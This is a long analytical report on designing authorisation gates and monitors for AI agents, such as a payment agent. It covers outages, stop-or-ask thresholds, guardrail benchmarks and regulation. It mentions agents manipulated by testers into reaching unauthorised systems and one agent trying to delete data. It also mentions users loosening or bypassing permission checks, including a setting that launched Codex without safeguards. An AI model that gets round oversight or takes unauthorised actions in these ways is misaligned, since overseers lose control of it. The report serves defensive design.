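Google and Cloudflare both sent a faulty change to their whole networks within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, but not configuration changes. It has now built a tool, Snapstone, that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses a change if something goes wrong. Google has also promised to distribute its data in stages.

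The drawback is slower protection, and Cloudflare had valued speed because attackers change their methods quickly. On 5 December 2025, it rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change caused a second outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further outages, concludes that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

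A payment company might still want a way to block a fraudulent account immediately. Using this route to add account numbers to an existing block list would be safer than using it to deliver new rules or code. Even so, a mistake could block a legitimate supplier everywhere at once.

Gradual release also doesn't catch faults that the early stages never trigger. Google had released its new quota check region by region without a problem because no policy used the faulty code. Before releasing a new rule, a company should therefore test the gate with deliberately bad inputs, such as blank fields, an oversized file and a supplier with no account number.

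During a release, different gates enforce different rules. If an agent's payment fails at one gate, it might succeed at another that still has the old rules. The company can prevent this by always sending each agent, or each supplier's invoices, to the same gate.

### Gates that fail separately

A company can also run several gates so that one failure does not stop everything, but putting them on separate machines is not enough. Google's Service Control ran in each region with its own database, but every copy had the same code and received the same blank fields, so they all crashed. Cloudflare now runs independent copies of some services for different groups of customers and updates them at different times. For example, in the system that runs customers' programs, free customers get changes first, so a bad change should affect only some of them before Cloudflare reverses it.

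If the payment company gives each of its four departments a separate gate, a broken supplier list in one department doesn't stop the others. But separate gates make a shared limit harder to enforce. Suppose the company's agents may spend $100,000 a day in total. If each gate applies the full limit without counting payments approved by the others, the agents could spend $400,000. If each gate gets a $25,000 limit instead, none can approve the $40,000 payment, even if the other departments spend nothing that day. A shared counter solves both problems, but all four gates then depend on it.

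The people who repair a gate also need access that doesn't depend on it. During Cloudflare's outages, its security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed for the repair. Customers without an active session could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was also down. Cloudflare has since created backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, though each route gives an intruder another possible way in. In April 2026, more than 200 people practised emergency procedures in a drill.

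### Different rules for reading and changing data

When a check fails, a gate could let the agent read data but hold any action that changes something. The payment agent could still open invoices and prepare transfers, but the gate would hold the transfers. Some work would continue, and most of it couldn't directly cause a loss.

Reading is not always safe. If the agent opens a file of employees' bank details, that exposure can't be undone, and a hijacked agent could then send the details to an outsider. Some requests that look like reading also change something, such as opening a web link that confirms an order. Holding up a change can also do harm, for example if the change would cancel a fraudulent transfer. So the company has to sort actions by their consequences, not by whether a tool's name contains "read" or "write".

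| Action while the approval server is down | Possible default | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Read an ordinary invoice | Allow under the last rules that worked | The agent may have lost permission since then |
| Read employees' bank details | Hold | Payroll may be late |
| Draft a payment | Allow | Someone may mistake the draft for an approved payment |
| Send $40,000 | Hold | The supplier may charge a late fee |
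| Freeze a suspicious payment | Allow for a limited time | An attacker may use freezes to delay real payments |

A gate could also let work continue if someone authorised it before the failure. Google's outage did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, according to BTW Media, and people who had already logged in to Cloudflare Access kept their sessions. Similarly, the payment agent could finish a batch that the finance manager approved at 9:00, even though the approval server failed at 9:05. The risk is again stale authority, because the gate would not receive an update if the manager withdrew the approval at 9:10.

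## How should a designer choose between stopping, asking and recording?

Outages are rare, but a gate also disrupts work on ordinary days, because somebody has to respond to its prompts and it stops some legitimate actions. A designer can measure much of this disruption before deciding what the gate should stop.

How many questions users get depends heavily on who reviews the agent's actions. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. With Auto-review, the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found a safer way to do four of them, and the other three interrupted a user. The reduction depends on the work and on the sandbox's settings, so a company whose agents mostly send payments shouldn't expect the same result.

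### What people do to avoid interruptions

Users who get too many prompts can change their settings so the agent stops asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

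Codex users also let commands run without approval. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command that begins with "python", and one settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without its safeguards. A strict gate may therefore stop fewer dangerous actions than a looser one that people leave switched on. To find out whether it does, a company has to count the actions that skip the gate as well as those it blocks.

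Fewer interruptions may also increase output. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). But these users may already have been more productive, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality, so the 25% is a poor estimate of what auto mode adds.

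### How small error rates add up

If false blocks are independent and occur at the 0.4% rate of Claude Code's classifier, a run of 500 checked actions would have two false blocks on average and about an 86.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996^500).

How long those two blocks delay the work depends on whether the agent can try another action or must wait for a person. Tiffany and colleagues found that on long tasks, an agent took 7 to 11 seconds on average to propose another action after Sapien blocked one. At that speed, two false blocks would delay the work by less than half a minute. If the gate instead waits for a person, the first false block could leave an agent that started at 10 p.m. idle all night.

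### Comparing the two mistakes

A designer can use these losses to set a rule for when to stop. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is unauthorised, given the information available to the gate. Let H be the loss from running an unauthorised action, and c the loss from blocking an authorised one. The simplest version of the rule assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

| | The action is authorised | The action is unauthorised |
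|---|---|---|
| The gate releases it | No cost | H |
| The gate blocks it | c | No cost |

Releasing the action has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when pH > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c / (c + H)

For the $40,000 invoice, suppose the company would lose the whole amount if the money went to the wrong account, and blocking a legitimate payment would cost $50 in staff time and late fees. The threshold is then 50/40,050, or about one in 800, and the gate should stop the payment if the probability that it is unauthorised is higher than that.

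Suppose the agent wants to edit a spreadsheet, and undoing a bad edit would take $20 of someone's time. If a false block still costs $50, the threshold is 50/70, or about 71%. The gate should record the edit and let it run, even if the edit is slightly more likely to be unauthorised than authorised.

The result for the edit depends on the assumption that a false block costs $50. If the agent can recover with a retry that costs five cents, the threshold falls to about 0.25%, and a strict gate becomes reasonable even for small edits. The cost of blocking can also rise suddenly, as it did when broken checks at Google and Cloudflare stopped many actions at once.

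Asking a person is different, because the question takes the same amount of a clerk's time whether or not the payment turns out to be authorised. Chow (1970) described the best rule for this case in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, for pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that such a system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the same comparison to language models that can either act or refer a decision to a person.

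If a question costs a, the gate should ask when pH > a, that is, when p > a/H. At $50 a question, the threshold for the invoice is 0.125%, almost the same as before. For the edit it is 250%, so the gate should never ask, because even a certain mistake would cost less than the question.

### When another check is worth paying for

The gate can also look for more information before it decides. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as how much better the agent's best decision is expected to turn out with the answer than without it. An agent should ask only if this value outweighs the burden of asking.

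Suppose a clerk can find out whether the account number is right by calling the supplier, and the call costs $10. The company can compare that $10 with the expected cost of deciding without the call.

| Probability that the $40,000 payment is unauthorised | Expected cost of releasing it | Expected cost of blocking it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $4 | $50 | Release it |
| 1% | $400 | $49.50 | Call the supplier |
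| 90% | $36,000 | $5 | Block it |

The call is the cheapest choice at any probability between 0.025% and 80%. For the spreadsheet edit, a $10 check is the cheapest choice only between 50% and 80%. A check has no value if its answer is unreliable, as when a clerk tries to verify a forged invoice by calling the number printed on it.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. But they set the value of a correct answer themselves, at 1 for guessing an animal and 10 for a diagnosis, so a company using the method would have to estimate its own losses.

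A rule that minimises the average cost can still accept a risk the company couldn't survive. If the $40,000 invoice has a 0.1% chance of causing a total loss, the expected loss is $40, which is less than the cost of a false block, so the rule releases the payment. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate with a second test, which limits the probability of a loss above a chosen size. A small firm that would close if it lost $40,000 could set that limit at 0.01%, and the gate would then hold the payment.

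### How later detection lowers the loss

H is the loss that remains after the company has done what it can to repair the damage. Suppose the company checks its bank statement every evening, notices 80% of mistaken payments, and recovers the money each time. The expected loss from a mistaken payment falls from $40,000 to $8,000. The threshold for stopping a payment rises from 0.12% to 0.62%, so the company could accept about five times as much doubt before stopping one.

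Monitoring can therefore justify a looser gate, but only for losses that someone can reverse. If the agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, noticing it that evening changes little. The 80% also has to be measured by testing the whole process, including the bank's response, because noticing a loss quickly doesn't guarantee a quick recovery, as PocketOS found.

### When nobody knows the probability

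This arithmetic needs a value for p, which the gate may not have when authority can't be verified. If the approval system has no entry for the invoice, the finance manager may have refused the payment, forgotten to record an approval, or never seen the invoice. The missing entry doesn't show how likely each explanation is.

Past payments are a limited guide to the risk of unauthorised ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one payment in 800 is unauthorised, a company would need to check about 2,400 payments and find no unauthorised ones. At 300 payments a month, that takes eight months, and fraudsters may change their methods afterwards.

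Even after an AI reviewer approves an action, the chance that the action is bad depends on how common bad actions were before review. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of unauthorised payments and blocks 0.4% of authorised ones, the rates Anthropic measured for its classifier on programming work. If one payment in 1,000 is unauthorised, a payment that passes review has about a 0.02% chance of being unauthorised, well below the threshold. If one in 100 is unauthorised, the chance is about 0.17%, which is above the threshold, so the gate should still stop the payment.

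The agent could estimate its own chance of being wrong, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found such estimates unreliable. They tested eight models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimated accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For the invoice, an error of one percentage point in the estimate is eight times the threshold.

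Fine-tuning helped Qwen3.5-9B calculate when to escalate, but it didn't supply the probability needed for that calculation. The fine-tuned model's decisions were almost perfect when the prompt contained a figure for accuracy. Without that figure, the model invented one and decided correctly only about 84% of the time.

Some guardrails calculate a risk score from how strongly outside content influenced an action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) shows that these guardrails can flag an action even though the user's permission for it hasn't changed. Settings that caught more unauthorised actions also flagged more harmless authorised ones. An invoice should influence a payment, so influence alone can't show whether the finance manager approved the payment.

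### Setting rules by class of action

A company can avoid estimating p for every action by deciding in advance how to treat each class of action. This often works because a precise estimate matters mainly when the losses from the two mistakes are similar. For the invoice, the decision is the same whether p is 1% or 10%. It would change only if someone had good grounds to believe that p is below 0.12%, and nobody does for an account number that the agent inferred. For the edit, the gate can let the action run unless there is strong evidence that it is unauthorised.

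Older work on pattern recognition offers some support for this. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Its experiments used remote-sensing images, so it supports separate thresholds for classes of agents' actions only by analogy.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. In its rule, an agent refers an action to a person if any of these conditions holds:

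- its estimated chance of success is below a threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost is above the agent's spending limit

An agent that is 99.9% confident about a $40,000 payment would still have to ask, because confidence cannot cancel the other two conditions.

Vorwerck reports that companies using Claude Code already set rules of this kind, which don't require anyone to estimate how likely the next command is to be wrong. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself.

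Auto mode has a rule that its classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

Class rules can be crude, though. A rule that holds every payment above $10,000 treats the monthly rent like a first payment to a stranger. The company can add exceptions, such as paying the rent automatically if the account and amount match the lease, but someone has to maintain each one. A class rule also relies on its author's guess about p and H, made once for many actions, but other people can read and challenge that guess before the agent acts.

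For actions that remain uncertain, a gate can use a reviewer that chooses between running the action, asking and refusing. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model trained to make this choice, with one threshold that operators adjust to their tolerance for risk. They have to set it by judgement and may need some trial and error to find a good value for a new workplace.

### Which rules suit a gate

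Some rules are hard to enforce before an action, even when a violation would be serious. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives six criteria for deciding whether a rule should be enforced by a gate.

| Criterion | Enforce before the action | Rely on design, people or later review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must prevent the harm beforehand | People can judge the harm mainly afterwards |
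| Observability | Software can see the facts it needs | An essential fact is missing or appears later |
| Clarity of the rule | Someone can write it as a precise test | It needs open-ended interpretation |
| Judgement | It needs little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | A log can show clearly what the control did | The evidence is ambiguous |

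Koch applies the criteria to an agent that buys goods for a company. A gate works well for a rule that only approved vendors may receive orders, because it can look up the vendor before it sends the order. It also works well for a rule that a person must approve any purchase above €5,000. It does not work well for a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly, because "fair" has no precise test. Koch therefore assigns that rule to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

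The criteria conflict for the $40,000 payment. The harm is immediate and hard to undo, which favours a gate, but the gate can't determine whether the supplier has changed banks. The company can resolve this by having the gate check instead whether the account number matches an entry that a clerk has confirmed by phone. If it doesn't match, the gate stops the payment and a clerk phones to confirm the account. This check is imperfect, since a confirmed entry can go out of date, but the gate can always complete it.

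Koch also recommends naming each control's owner and the evidence the control must produce. For the account rule, the owner might be the head of accounts, and the evidence would include the date of the phone call. The criteria are rules of thumb, and Koch has not tested whether companies that follow them make better choices.

### Whether gates lower or raise task success

Blocking a forbidden action can increase the number of tasks an agent completes, because the action itself can ruin a task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The airline's software would carry out any correctly formatted request, even one to cancel a ticket that the written policy did not allow the agent to cancel. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

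Reddy and colleagues added four gates that compared each proposed change with the airline's records. With GPT-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials found almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

One of the four gates produced most of the benefit. In an audit, the gate on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked something, while the gate on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. The four gates looked useful as a group, so a company that measured only their combined effect would have kept the baggage gate.

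The gates gave no clear benefit on a set of retail tasks, where the shop's software already rejected forbidden requests. One gate also had a bug that blocked corrected requests the software would have accepted. A designer should therefore find out what the software already rejects before adding a gate.

Rules written by software can fail in stranger ways. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model's rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the authentication tools, so no conversation could continue. Yu and colleagues added fixed checks to find such defects, and only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline remained.

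With the surviving rules, the share of changes to the airline's records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and task success rose on several of the benchmark's measures. On a set of banking tasks, the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 46.5% to zero. But in one task, the gate blocked a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill itself. The same rule would block the supplier invoice, and the company would probably want it blocked, as long as a clerk then called the supplier.

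The most direct comparison of advising and enforcing comes from Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. An agent worked through a project while the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others again. The agent had to do each permitted step once and refuse the rest. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model four levels of help:

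| Help for the agent | Episodes with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 38% |
| An accurate checklist of finished and cancelled steps | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

In one episode, the agent repeated a step that the checklist had marked as done. The test favours the gate, because even a program that attempted every requested step would score nearly 100% with the gate in place. When Zhang and colleagues let the model reason before each turn, the gate was no longer significantly better than the instructions.

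On another benchmark, PM-Bench, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text that it was time to act. Showing it the record worked at least as well as giving it instructions or enforcing them. When the gate enforced its own interpretation of the text, a smaller model did worse than it did with the conversation alone. This fits Koch's criteria, since enforcement helped when the rule depended on a recorded fact but could do harm when the rule depended on a judgement that the gate got wrong.

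The effect also depends on the model. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a gate improved the results of agents running Claude Sonnet. In one case, it blocked an unwanted forwarded message but kept the calendar event the user had asked for. In an exploratory test with Qwen, the gate lowered task success.

Two further studies measured how restrictions affect task success on ordinary work. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a gate on τ²-bench with and without an explanation for each denial, and *Permission Denied* (2026) ran programming agents under stricter security policies. The table compares the results of these and the other studies.

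| Test | Success without a gate or restriction | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks, GPT-5.2 (Reddy and colleagues) | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Airline tasks, a larger Qwen model (Zhang and colleagues) | 39% | 54% |
| Retail tasks (Reddy and colleagues) | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Banking tasks without attacks (Yu and colleagues) | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Customer service, denials explained (*LEANGUARD*) | 72.7% | 70.9% |
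| Customer service, denials unexplained (*LEANGUARD*) | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Programming under a strict policy, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Permission Denied*) | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| Long office tasks, four models (Tiffany and colleagues) | 45 of 80 | 43 of 80 |

Several of these losses, including those in retail and banking, are small enough to be due to chance. In *LEANGUARD*, the drop was statistically significant only when the agent got no explanation, which is a reason to tell the agent why an action was denied. Qin and colleagues found larger losses with AIRGuard, so a small loss isn't guaranteed.

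Success rates also leave out time and money. In *Permission Denied*, the strict policy raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol from $41.65 to $51.67, or 24%. Sapien increased the average time for a long task from 548 to 679 seconds, also 24%, mostly because it had to write policies. A company can include the extra time and money in c, although it spends them on every task, even when the gate blocks nothing.

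### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

The table applies these considerations to six of the invoice agent's actions. If nobody answers a question from the gate, the action stays on hold.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File an invoice in a folder | Record | Someone can move the invoice back for less than a question would cost |
| Draft a payment with an unreadable account number | Warn the clerk | No money moves, and the warning shows the clerk what to check before anyone sends it |
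| Pay $800 to a regular supplier's confirmed account | Record, but stop if the day's total exceeds a limit | The gate can check the account and the amount, and the limit prevents the agent from splitting a large payment into small ones |
| Pay $40,000 to an account number the agent inferred | Stop and ask | A $10 call can prevent a $40,000 loss, and the finance manager still has to approve the payment |
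| Change a supplier's bank details in the register | Stop until a second person has called the supplier | Later payments rely on the register, so a false entry would pass every future account check |
| Email employees' bank details to an outside address | Always block | Nobody can undo the disclosure, and an employee with the right permission can send the file if there is a real need |

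## What do laws and standards require?

A company whose agent pays invoices can mostly decide for itself which of the agent's actions to stop. In some other kinds of work, the law partly decides this. It can require a check before an action takes effect, a way for a person to intervene, or only a record. Most rules written for AI require one of the last two. Firmer duties to check first come from securities trading rules, which predate AI agents.

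### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess whether a person should get credit, or help run the electricity supply. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but one that rejects job applicants usually would be. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

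Article 14, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, covers human oversight. Articles 12, 19 and 26 contain the main duties for logging and for deployers.

| Provision | Duty | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Records |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Records |
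| Article 14(4) | The person overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | Ability to intervene |
| Article 26(5) | A deployer with reason to think the system may present a risk must suspend its use | A stop once someone has recognised the danger |
| Article 14(5) | Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two people have separately confirmed it | Prevention before the act |

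Article 14(4) requires that a person be able to interrupt the system, but it does not require the system to stop automatically when it cannot verify authority or policy. Suppose a hiring agent is about to reject 500 applicants, and the file with the company's selection policy won't load. Article 14(4) does not require the agent to hold the rejections. If the agent sends them all within a minute, the stop button helps only if somebody is watching and presses it in time.

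A lawyer could argue that Article 14 indirectly requires a gate. Oversight must be effective and match the system's risks and autonomy, and a button that nobody can press in time is hardly effective. The Act's preamble gives this argument some support because, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it refers to built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, and a gate fits that description. But a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't create duties of its own. The passage also doesn't specify what the constraint should do when a check returns no result, so it supports having a gate more clearly than it supports having one that fails closed.

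The rule on biometric identification is the closest the Act comes to requiring a control that halts an action. The deployer may not act on a face match that only one person has confirmed, whether the second person disagreed or was unavailable. The text that DATUREX reproduces includes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the two-person check as disproportionate. The Act also lets providers assign some oversight measures to the deployer, so the two confirmations could be a written office procedure that a hurried employee could skip, instead of software that blocks the next step.

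Article 12 sets a general duty for most high-risk systems to keep logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For remote biometric identification, it also requires the log to show when each use began and ended and who confirmed the match. It does not specifically require other systems to record who approved an action or whether the approval came before the action, so a log could meet the general duty without showing that an approval came late.

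None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. A working paper submitted with GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

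### Checks before a trade

In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, adopted in 2010) covers brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit, have a price or size out of range, or appear to be duplicates. A rejected order never reaches the exchange, so the rule requires prevention. The broker generally has to keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't switch them off. The rule applies equally whether a person, a conventional program or an AI agent composed the order.

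The rule's wording matters when a check gives no answer. Brokers must prevent orders *unless* they meet the regulatory requirements that apply before entry. An order whose status is unknown has not met them, so the natural reading is that the broker should hold it. But the size check covers orders that *exceed* a limit. If missing price data prevents the software from calculating an order's value, as happened at Citigroup, nobody has shown that the order exceeds the limit. The wording doesn't settle whether the broker may let that order through, but doing so might still break the rule, because the broker's controls have to be reasonably designed.

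Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to apply limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages they send, before the order goes out. A firm must automatically block or cancel an order from a trader who it knows has no permission to trade that instrument. It must also have a *kill functionality*, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The American rule doesn't list a kill function. It imposes a duty to record and inform, by requiring that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

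The EU rules also let a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This is much harder than clearing Citigroup's soft blocks, which took a single click.

Under both sets of rules, each firm sets its own limits. Legislators therefore don't have to guess what a normal order looks like, but a firm can pass its own check even if its limit is far too high.

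Since October 2025, Regulation (EU) 2024/886 has required banks in the euro area to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before a credit transfer. If it doesn't, the bank must warn the payer, who can still send the money. If an agent is making the $40,000 payment, the warning may reach only the agent, so the company would need its own control to stop the payment. The check would also miss an outdated account number if the account still belongs to the supplier.

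### Official guidance on agents

Governments have published guidance on agents' identity and permissions, but it is mostly voluntary. In February 2026, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify an agent, limit what it may do, and trace its actions to the person it acts for. The paper asked for comments and created no duties.

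An older NIST catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is more definite about broken checks. Its "fail secure" control requires that a system not enter an unsecure state when a device protecting its boundary, such as a firewall, fails. NIST includes this control in the baseline for US federal systems where a breach would do the most damage. A gate between an agent and a payment system has a similar function to a firewall, although the control was not written for tool calls.

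Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data, give it a traceable identity, and define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, particularly a high-stakes or irreversible one. An organisation that follows this advice would prevent its agents from taking some actions, but the framework is not law.

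For financial firms, the most detailed international list comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes controls of every kind:

- To prevent an action, a firm can require human approval or two authorisations for transactions above a certain value. It can also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment.
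- To intervene, it can use a kill switch, which may shut the system down completely or hand work back to people in stages.
- To keep records, it can maintain an audit trail of the agent's transactions and document the tools and data the agent used at each step.

The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and it considers oversight effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

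The FSB describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, kept them voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). At a large life insurer in one of the FSB's case studies, testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The FSB therefore recognises the danger, but a bank that ignores its suggestion of dual authorisation breaks no FSB rule.

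American bank supervisors have left a similar gap. GOLDAi's working paper reports that in April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their guidance on the risks of banks' models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies considered them too new and fast-changing. Banks therefore have to choose controls for agents under their general duty to manage risk. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on the subject.

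### Proposals to make stopping compulsory

Several authors propose a rule that an action must have no effect if its authority can't be verified. None of the proposals below is an adopted standard or the FSB's view.

Two of them are internet drafts, which individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force without its endorsement. In one, Das, whose scheme for single-use permissions was described earlier, specifies that a failed final check must not "merely create an alert while allowing the consequence to proceed". The draft is marked as a work in progress and expires on 13 March 2027 unless renewed.

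The other draft applies the same idea to legislation. Das (2026), in *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws*, argues that risk assessments, certificates and logs can show that a rule existed but can't stop a machine from breaking it. Under this design, an organisation would translate a legal requirement, such as human approval, into a condition that software can test. An action would go ahead only if the software confirmed the condition for that exact action. Das leaves it to lawyers and regulators to decide what the law requires, and does not claim that using the design amounts to compliance with the AI Act.

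The sample procedure in this draft returns DENY both when the recipient is prohibited and when it can't verify a required approval. This would stop the action in either case, but it doesn't separate a refusal from a missing answer, as Fernandez does.

Das limits the second proposal to high-stakes uses such as defence, critical infrastructure and satellites, because the cost and rigidity would be disproportionate elsewhere. An unauthorised action can do enormous damage in these uses, but a system may also have no safe state to wait in. If an agent needs to disconnect part of a power grid to prevent a wider blackout and the approval server is down, enforcing "no effect" could allow the blackout. A legal duty to fail closed would need an exception for such cases, and the exception would need its own authorisation.

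The FSB received similar proposals during its consultation. The comments it published (FSB, 2026) include those of bankers' associations and small AI companies. In GOLDAi's submission, founder Malka Sprung proposes that the institution make an explicit decision before any consequential action. The decision would identify who requested the action, under what delegated authority, which policies and facts applied, and whether any conditions were attached. An auditor could later reconstruct it without relying on the model's explanation. Sprung discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent, and reports no comparison with other designs.

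11/11 AI's *Execution Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Infrastructure* (2026), which accompanied another submission, proposes denying actions by default whenever authorisation is missing, invalid, expired or impossible to evaluate. Its design labels FAIL_CLOSED and PENDING_REVIEW separately from DENIED, so staff would learn more than they would from Das's single verdict. The company argues that its gate improves on a kill switch because every action starts out blocked, so nobody has to reach a switch in time. This is a good argument about speed, but it doesn't address the risk that a broken gate could block every payment at a bank. 11/11 AI has patents pending on its technology and does not claim market adoption or regulatory endorsement.

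Futurium's *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on a forum hosted by the European Commission, compares compulsory gates to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections. It argues that a browser using HTTPS refuses to connect without a valid certificate. The comparison supports the proposal less than it seems to, because although browsers strictly check a certificate's signature and expiry date, for years they connected anyway when they could not check whether it had been revoked.

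### The case for flexible duties

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large financial firms, opposes detailed requirements. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, GFMA (2026) argues that rigid, technology-specific expectations would soon be obsolete, and that examples in official guidance should not become requirements. It also objects to wording that might require human oversight of every use of AI. For low-risk work, it says automated controls, alerts and independent tests may be effective and easier to sustain than manual reviews that add nothing.

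GFMA's preference is unsurprising because its members would bear the cost of strict rules, but the experiments on approval fatigue support part of its case. A law that required a person to approve every action would produce many unread prompts. GFMA wants supervisors to judge whether oversight works in practice, rather than whether a review step formally exists. It also accepts that approving agents before release is not enough and asks the FSB to address continuous monitoring while they run, though monitoring alone would not stop a mistaken transfer.

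Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. She chairs the FSB committee to which GFMA addressed its letter.

Das would exempt low-stakes uses, and GFMA accepts stronger controls where the stakes are high. They still disagree about whether the law should prescribe what happens when a check fails in high-stakes cases, or let each firm show that its own arrangement is good enough.

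Trading rules suggest a way to combine a fixed requirement with some flexibility. A regulator could require a bank to hold any AI agent's payment above a certain amount until the bank has verified the approval, but let the bank choose the amount and the technology. This would avoid most of the obsolescence that worries GFMA, while barring the bank from sending a large unverified payment when a server times out. The regulator would still have to review the amounts, since a bank could set one so high that the rule never applied. It would also have to require a tested procedure for urgent payments during an outage.
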